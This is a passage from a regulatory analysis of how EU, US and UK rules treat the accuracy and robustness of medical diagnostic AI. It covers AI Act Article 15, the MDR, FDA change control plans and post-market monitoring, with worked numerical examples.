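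**Paragraph 4**, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The change of image format that disabled the kidney model in Toronto is clearly such an inconsistency. A new mix of patients is less clearly one, because it is neither an error nor a fault, and the Act covers it more directly in its rules on data.

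The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A sepsis model would have a similar problem if it were retrained on patients whom doctors had treated because of its alerts. But if the provider retrains the model only occasionally, it may not count as a system that keeps learning.

**Paragraph 5** requires protection against attackers who tamper with the training data, the model or its inputs. Adversarial training is one defence, but Mouton and colleagues found that it can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Meeting this requirement can therefore make it harder to meet the same article's accuracy requirement. Under the 2026 revision, products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting this paragraph, but that law excludes medical devices.

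### Linked duties on risk, data, instructions and monitoring

Article 9 requires a risk management system. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, so they cannot choose a threshold to fit the results. When choosing risk management measures, they must consider how the Act's requirements interact and strike an appropriate balance in meeting them.

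Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. This is the Act's closest reference to distribution shift. A provider who trained a prostate model only on images from 3-tesla scanners would struggle to justify selling it to clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners.

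The provider defines the intended purpose and can narrow it, for instance to one type of scanner. This is a reasonable way to deal with a known weakness if hospitals respect the limit. Article 9 also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, so a restriction is not enough if many hospitals will predictably ignore it.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy a hospital can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider who knows that the AUC falls by 0.05 on another manufacturer's scanners has to disclose this.

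Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that "specific persons" includes individual patients. They propose training many models of similar accuracy and checking how often they disagree about each person. If n₁ models predict disease and n₀ do not, the conflict ratio is

min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

When 120 models give one answer and 80 give the other, the ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. A different model with similar accuracy could easily have given this patient the opposite answer, much like the retrained copies that D'Amour and colleagues studied. On simulated data, training the models on random resamples revealed most of the disagreement, much of which was missed when they were all trained on the same sample.

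The method has two weaknesses for clinical use. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted models as similar even when their accuracy was up to ten points below the best, so some of the disagreement may come from less accurate models. More importantly, models that rely on the same shortcut will agree and all be wrong, so a low ratio is weak evidence of safety at a new hospital.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after sale, for as long as the system is in use. Hospitals must also monitor the system's performance. Providers can choose their own monitoring techniques, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Retraining the model counts as a substantial modification if it was not planned in the original assessment and it affects compliance. Providers who expect to recalibrate regularly therefore have good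 reason to describe those changes in the original assessment.

A provider that builds on another company's language model must have a written agreement with that company about information and technical access. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests also asking which contractual safeguards will keep accuracy at an appropriate level. This question is just as useful for medical products, because suppliers sometimes change their models without notice.

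### What the Medical Device Regulation already requires

The general requirements in Annex I of the MDR already cover much of this. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. Software must also perform repeatably and reliably, in line with its intended use.

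Manufacturers demonstrate this through a clinical evaluation, in which they specify and justify the level of clinical evidence the device needs. After sale, they must gather data on its performance and use them to update the assessment of benefit and risk. The MDR also prohibits misleading claims about performance. Advertising a score from hospitals similar to those in the training data as if it applied everywhere could well break this rule.

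Weighing benefit against risk can lead to a different choice from comparing accuracy, and a model's stability is a good legal argument only if it benefits patients. Of the two models described earlier, A was 94% accurate at familiar sites and 80% at new ones, while B was 91% and 87% accurate. Under the first pattern of errors assumed for them, a manufacturer who chose B for its stability would have to explain why avoiding 100 false alarms at new sites was worth missing 30 more cases. Under the second pattern, B missed fewer cases than A at new sites and would be much easier to defend.

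The MDR has no detailed rules on training data and no explicit duty to report accuracy for specific groups. The AI Act will add the most on these points.

### Four choices behind a claim of accuracy

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that accuracy claims always depend on value judgements, even when they look purely technical. They identify four choices a provider must make and illustrate them with software that detects melanoma.

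The first choice is which metric to use. The researchers mention an app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could come close to that score by clearing everyone. Accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. A provider can give missed cases more weight, but the researchers note that weighing a death against the efficiency of a health service is ethically controversial. With net benefit, the weighting is at least explicit.

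The second choice is how to balance several metrics. A common way to combine sensitivity (Se) and positive predictive value (PPV) is

F_β = (1 + β²) · PPV · Se / (β² · PPV + Se)

where a higher β gives more importance to sensitivity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that its effect is not linear. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 95% and a PPV of 20%, and another has 80% and 40%.

| | Sensitivity 95%, PPV 20% | Sensitivity 80%, PPV 40% |
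|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| F₂ | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| F₄ | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A provider who chose β = 2 to favour sensitivity would still select the model that misses four times as many melanomas. Reporting the two measures separately avoids this problem, but the provider then needs a threshold for each.

The third choice is which data to measure performance on. A test set balanced by two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses has 96 combinations, and melanoma is rare enough to leave many of them nearly empty. The provider has to decide which groups matter most and whether to balance the set by camera, which affects how well the score measures robustness to distribution shift.

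The fourth choice is how well the software must perform. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, but that lower performance may be enough if the software only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

They convincingly conclude that the Act doesn't clearly answer these questions, but they deliberately exclude the MDR from their analysis. For medical devices, the MDR narrows the fourth choice considerably, because it requires the benefits to outweigh the risks in the intended use. It still doesn't specify how many false alarms equal one missed melanoma.

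### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), makes a similar argument about robustness. They cite a technical report on neural networks, adopted in Europe as a standard, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no medical model could do. Building on Freiesleben and Grote's definition, they argue that a provider must specify what should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

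Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images tested robustness to different kinds of change. The first tested a network for detecting kidney cancer on tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The second trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American ones. Both compared the AUC before and after the change. Each study could report a "robust" network, but a hospital could not infer from either result how the network would perform under the other kind of change.

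For most hospitals, testing a model on new scanners and different patients is more urgent than testing it against attacks. Such changes are routine, whereas an attack requires someone with a motive and access to the images. Article 15 covers both, so a provider has to address both. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the article to a broader set of checks, including stress tests, drift detection and a review of calibration.

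Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to more specific ones for each field, which would list the changes that matter in that field. They also propose a shared collection of tests that providers could update as methods improve. These proposals would reduce arbitrary choices, but someone would still have to decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable.

### Does "appropriate" accuracy mean the highest score?

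The AI Act does not appear to oblige a provider to sell the model with the highest benchmark score. One reason is that the legislators chose to require an "appropriate" level of accuracy in Article 15 rather than the highest possible level. By contrast, the same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

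The technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the Act also includes any decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the requirements. This suggests that the provider does not always have to choose the top-scoring model.

Accuracy in the Act's sense refers to the task a system was designed for, so it can differ from a benchmark score. If half of future patients come from new sites, model B is more accurate than model A at that task, even though A scores higher on the benchmark. Selling A could therefore breach Article 15 if 80% accuracy is inadequate at hospitals within its intended purpose.

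Article 8 of the AI Act is the main limit on how much accuracy a provider can give up for robustness. It requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, a phrase the MDR also uses. Tamponi and colleagues understand state-of-the-art practice as widely accepted good practice at a given time, so one record-breaking paper doesn't set the standard. But if several devices already detect 95% of cancers at the kinds of hospital a provider wants to supply, a new device that detects 88% would need a very good justification. A smaller performance gap between hospitals would probably not be enough.

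The provider also has to show that the loss of accuracy was necessary. Pretraining and suitable image alterations sometimes improve performance at both familiar and new hospitals. A provider that tried neither can hardly claim to have reduced the risk as far as technically feasible.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law, guidelines or adopted standards that explain what level of accuracy is appropriate. The view that a justified lower score is lawful therefore rests only on the legal text, which supports it well. A notified body could still reject a particular justification.

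### A file that defends the lower score

*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which concerns generative AI, proposes a way to turn "appropriate" into a number that an auditor can check. The lowest acceptable performance in use is

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

where τ_baseline is the level the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the largest loss it considers tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a benchmark or standard.

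Suppose a provider uses accuracy at familiar sites as the baseline, with a δ of 5 points and a floor of 85%. Model B must reach 86% at new sites and passes with 87%, while Model A must reach 89% and fails with 80%. With a δ of 15 points and a floor of 75%, Model A would need only 79%, so both models would pass. The formula shows which values the provider chose for δ and the floor, but an auditor still has to examine the reasons for them.

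A file that defends the choice of B could contain the following.

| Entry | Content for model B | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Which patients, hospitals and scanners the model is for, and the expected share of new sites | AI Act, Articles 3 and 13 |
| Metrics | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration, with reasons for choosing them | AI Act, Annex IV |
| Thresholds | The floor and the tolerable loss, with a date before the final tests | AI Act, Article 9 |
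| Results | Both models at familiar and new sites, by patient group, with confidence intervals | AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 and Annex IV |
| Trade-off | Why A was less suitable, and which methods failed to improve both scores | AI Act, Article 9 and Annex IV |
| State of the art | Comparison with similar devices and current clinical practice | AI Act, Article 8; MDR, Annex I |
| Benefit and risk | Missed cases and false alarms, and their consequences for patients | MDR, Annex I and Article 61 |
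| Instructions | Expected performance, and the conditions that lower it | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 |
| Monitoring | What the provider will measure, and which result will prompt action | AI Act, Article 72; MDR, Article 83 |

The law doesn't expressly require the rejected model's results, but including them is sensible because a reviewer needs both models' results to judge the trade-off. The comparison should also show whether chance could explain A's lead on the benchmark. If it could, the choice would be much easier to defend.

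The entry on benefit and risk is the most likely to get the file rejected. If the errors follow the first pattern, a provider who reported only accuracy would hide B's extra missed cases, which matter most to patients.

### The timetable and the proposed revision of the MDR

The July 2026 revision delayed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council set these dates:

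| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt delegated acts that limit overlapping requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
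| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to AI in medical devices |

The separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. When a triage model is also a medical device, the revision requires its provider to follow the assessment procedure in the MDR. It is less clear which of the two application dates the provider must meet.

The Act lets the Commission adopt rules, called delegated acts, that limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law offers equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. These rules could therefore limit Article 15 for medical devices. The Commission could plausibly argue that the MDR already covers performance and risk management. It would be harder to argue this for representative data and accuracy for specific groups, since the MDR has no equally detailed rules on either.

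A provider that sells the first unit of a device model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect some public hospitals. The exemption might lead a provider to put off retraining an AI model that has deteriorated if the new version would have to meet the whole Act. The MDR's duties on performance and surveillance would still apply to the old version.

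In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, where Article 15 does not apply directly. The July 2026 revision of the Act moved only machinery to Section B. Article 15 will therefore apply to medical devices from August 2028 unless Parliament and the Council adopt the December proposal or a delegated act limits the article's application.

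Manufacturers could still face similar duties if devices were moved to Section B. For machinery, the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. If lawmakers treated devices the same way, manufacturers would find the requirements in one law instead of two.

### Where the standards stand

Providers can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers can use other methods, but must then prove those methods adequate.

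The standards missed their original deadline, which Tamponi and colleagues give as 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional, temporary measures to speed up the work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on quality management, EN 18286, as published in 2026. The standard on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft, which the two bodies sent to their members for comment in May.

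The committee first wrote a joint draft for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. The draft completed its committee stage on 5 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025), and the German standards body lists the 2026 version among its drafts (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). But DIN also lists separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5), which both began on 4 August 2026. The committee may intend these to replace the joint draft, though DIN gives no reason for the split. A provider preparing for 2028 should therefore be cautious about building its tests around the joint draft.

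Separate standards could make it easier to specify what robustness means, but they may not be much more specific about medicine. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as guidance that is not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure and leave value judgements to providers. For example, a general standard might require a mammography provider to justify its sensitivity threshold, but is unlikely to set one.

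The revised Act also requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and product laws, but it sets no date for the standards. A joint standard for the AI Act and the MDR could define typical changes in scanners, patient mix and coding, and explain how to test for them.

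## What regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom ask for

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the same diagnostic model in the United States. American law has no single article on accuracy and robustness like the EU's Article 15. Some companies must show that a device is safe and effective, but most show that it is equivalent to one already on sale.

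Companies must follow the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the regulations under it. FDA guidance is nonbinding even when final, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on updates to AI models, is final guidance. The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on the evidence a company should submit, as a draft in January 2025 and still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The FDA issued *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on performance in use, and *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) for discussion only.

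### 510(k) clearance and the older device

The main route to market is 510(k) clearance. The company compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use and is substantially equivalent. According to the FDA, the predicate need not contain AI, as long as the new device's AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* points out that this route does not require independent evidence that the device is safe and effective.

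Two other routes do require a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices.

Equivalence is a relative standard, so meeting it is little evidence by itself of how a device will perform at new hospitals. Suppose a predicate detects 85% of cases at the hospitals where its maker tested it but only 70% elsewhere, and nobody has measured the 70%. A new device that also detects 85% at similar hospitals looks equivalent, although neither company knows how its product performs elsewhere. Evidence from new sites has to come from the performance tests that the FDA asks for alongside the comparison.

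The standard also lets a company choose a more stable model with a lower benchmark score, because the model has to match the predicate device, not the best model the company could have built.

### Test data, subgroups and sites

In its draft guidance, the FDA comes close to asking for external validation. It recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, such as a mix of academic and community hospitals. It asks companies that rely on foreign data to explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The agency may want a higher proportion of US data for AI devices than for other devices, because models can be more sensitive to quirks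 in the data.

Testing at three sites provides modest evidence of robustness. If one in five hospitals uses a scanner on which the model fails, three hospitals chosen at random will include no hospital with that scanner about 51% of the time (0.8³). With ten hospitals, the figure falls to 11%. A company can improve a three-site test by choosing sites with different equipment, but only if it already suspects that equipment matters.

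The FDA also asks for results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera. It does so because averages can hide poor results in some groups and models can rely on shortcuts. However, a company needs enough patients in a group for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific claim about that group. A reviewer could therefore be unable to tell whether a low score at one site is due to chance.

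Several other recommendations address problems that have misled earlier evaluations:

- The company should set its criteria for success before the test and justify them clinically.
- It should prepare test images only in ways that match real use. The kidney model in Toronto failed because its new images arrived in a different file format.
- It should describe how it established the true diagnosis and how uncertain that diagnosis is. The AUC of a sepsis model, for example, depends heavily on the definition of sepsis.
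- It should explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells, since retrained copies can behave differently at new sites.

When the risk justifies it, the company should also test the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". As in Europe, the company initially decides which changes are foreseeable and how much performance may fall.

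### How a change control plan works

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA, which can discourage it from retraining a model that has deteriorated. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the plan exactly.

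The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The December 2024 text recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the planned changes. A modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The device has to stay within its intended use after the changes.

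Suppose a company sells a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and its plan allows yearly retraining. The company tests the current and retrained versions on the same patients from four hospitals that supplied no training data. The two versions have the same specificity but different sensitivity.

| Hospital | Patients with a pneumothorax | Found by current version | Found by retrained version |
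|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 340 (85%) | 364 (91%) |
| 2 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 273 (91%) |
| 3 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 180 (90%) |
| 4 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 76 (76%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 893 (89%) |

The retrained version finds 43 more cases overall but 9 fewer at hospital 4. Whether the company can release this version depends on what it wrote in the plan.

The description of modifications has to state whether all hospitals will receive the same version or versions can differ between them. If the plan allows only uniform updates, updating hospitals 1 to 3 but not hospital 4 would probably depart from it. A plan that allows local differences has to specify the conditions that justify one, and a worse result in a local test would be an obvious condition to include.

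The modification protocol must contain the acceptance criteria. If the only criterion is that overall sensitivity must not fall, the retrained version passes, and the company can install it at hospital 4 without asking the FDA. If the plan also prohibits a drop in sensitivity of more than five points at any hospital, the version fails. The FDA wants the company to commit in the plan to recording such a failure and not releasing the change. The agency also asks which subgroups need evaluation and how the company will prevent an improvement in one area from causing an unacceptable loss in another. But the company proposes the criteria, so the plan will have a rule for individual hospitals only if the company includes one or the reviewers insist on it.

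Such a rule also needs enough patients. Suppose that at hospital 4 the retrained version finds four cases that the current version missed, but misses 13 that the current version found. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Checking four hospitals raises the risk of a false alarm.

A stricter rule would require the 95% confidence interval for each hospital to exclude a loss of more than five points. At hospital 4 the interval would extend about eight points either way, so even a version with no observed loss would fail. With the same rate of disagreement, the company would need about 260 patients with a pneumothorax from each hospital for such a version to pass.

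If the model fails the test, the company looks for the cause. It can repeat the test if the cause has nothing to do with the plan, for example if a faulty transfer corrupted hospital 4's images. Otherwise, it could retrain the model again, but testing each new version on the same patients would gradually fit the model to the test. The FDA asks how the company will prevent this when it reuses test data.

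The company would probably need a new submission before releasing the failed version. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

The agency also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Otherwise small losses could accumulate. If a plan allowed a loss of two points a year relative to the previous version, a device could lose ten points of sensitivity in five years without failing a test.

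In the impact assessment, the company would need to discuss the risk that retraining mainly on images from large hospitals makes the model worse at small ones, and explain how its tests control that risk. After a release, it should tell users how performance has changed and monitor the results. The FDA asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. Such criteria would matter most at hospitals not included in the tests, where a loss of sensitivity would appear only after the update.

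### Performance in use

A change control plan covers changes to the model, but patients and equipment can change while the model stays the same. In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA acknowledged that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in a changing clinic. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and companies use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. It was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

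Manufacturers must currently report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Its draft guidance recommends that they also look for changes in patients, inputs and performance, but the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) clearance. A gradual loss of sensitivity may never lead to an injury report, because a doctor who finds a missed tumour a year later may not connect it with the software.

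### Generative AI and the August 2026 discussion paper

Generative models are harder to test before sale because users can ask them almost anything and their answers vary. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach the FDA is considering that resembles how doctors qualify. A product would first be tested on benchmarks for clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to generalise. The company would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, using past patient data, a silent trial, review by clinicians or a prospective study.

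The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the product acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A program that tells a patient to go to hospital would need more evidence than one that gives a doctor a risk score. The FDA also recognises that a chatbot's risk can change within one conversation, because it can start with general information and become more directive.

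The agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data. This might help keep questions from getting into the models' training data, a weakness of public medical exams. The test data would not show how a product performs with a particular hospital's records, which the second stage is meant to test.

Companies that build on another firm's language model also face the risk that the supplier will change it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, whoever supplied the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests a voluntary file through which suppliers could give the agency confidential information about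 their models, for use in reviewing products built on them.

The most important question for robustness is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that it will. The agency offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to make the trade. She also objects that the paper does not explain how a company should set the design requirements that determine its acceptance criteria. Without those requirements, a company could monitor a product carefully and still not know which results count as failures.

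The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington says formal guidance may take months or years, noting that key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar discussion paper in 2019. The FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

### Trials and recalls of cleared devices

Lunde (2026) reviewed the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and searched for related trials and publications. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices, but only 1% of those were linked to a prospective trial.

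These figures show a serious lack of evidence about benefit, but they don't measure robustness. A company may have tested a model on past images from ten hospitals without registering a trial, and that test could provide substantial evidence about the model's stability. A trial at one hospital could show that a device saves lives there without showing that it would work elsewhere. The searches may also have missed trials that did not name the device clearly.

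In a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, described by Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some problems. But the share of early recalls may be higher because the number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and many have not been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

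We cannot tell from a count of recalls how many resulted from distribution shift, because companies may also recall devices for software bugs, hardware faults or labelling errors. A model that misses more cancers at one hospital than at others may never be recalled if nobody notices. A higher number of recalls could also reflect a more attentive manufacturer.

Reports of individual incidents have similar limits. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunction or injury involving a surgical navigation system before its maker added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed and can't establish the cause, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. We also can't tell whether the rate of incidents rose without knowing how many operations used the system in each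 period.

### The United Kingdom and the case for oversight in use

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required device manufacturers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. These rules cover medical devices in general, including those with AI.

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI during 2026 from the approval stage to the period when products are in use. He describes conditional authorisation combined with duties to monitor products after sale. His description fits the United States only loosely, because the FDA's 2026 paper proposes no policy.

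The case for this move is strong because no test before sale can include a scanner, diagnosis code or treatment that does not yet exist. In the British breast screening programme mentioned earlier, a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI system's recall rate, which only monitoring could have revealed. Regulators who can rely on monitoring may also be able to authorise useful products sooner.

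Harvey warns, however, that patients and developers will benefit only if someone funds and enforces the monitoring. A decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. If a regulator accepts weaker evidence before a product is sold and the monitoring then fails, patients are less protected than under the old system.

How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity depends on who does the monitoring. The small hospital in the earlier example, with 40 sepsis cases a year, would need years to detect a ten-point fall and would miss about 14 additional cases in that time. A manufacturer that pooled data from 100 such hospitals would have enough cases in about two weeks, once it had the diagnoses. Pooling can hide a failure at one hospital, so funding has to cover local checks as well.

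The FDA has not decided how to divide this work. Arnold & Porter report that it is asking what manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should each do. Enforcement also needs staff, and five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key people. A government spokesperson said it was trying to increase capacity.

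The FDA can already make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. When it authorises a new type of device through De Novo classification, it can also make a monitoring plan a "special control", a binding requirement for that type. Later devices of the same type would then need a monitoring plan to obtain 510(k) clearance. The FDA could therefore require monitoring for new types of AI device without waiting for a general rule.
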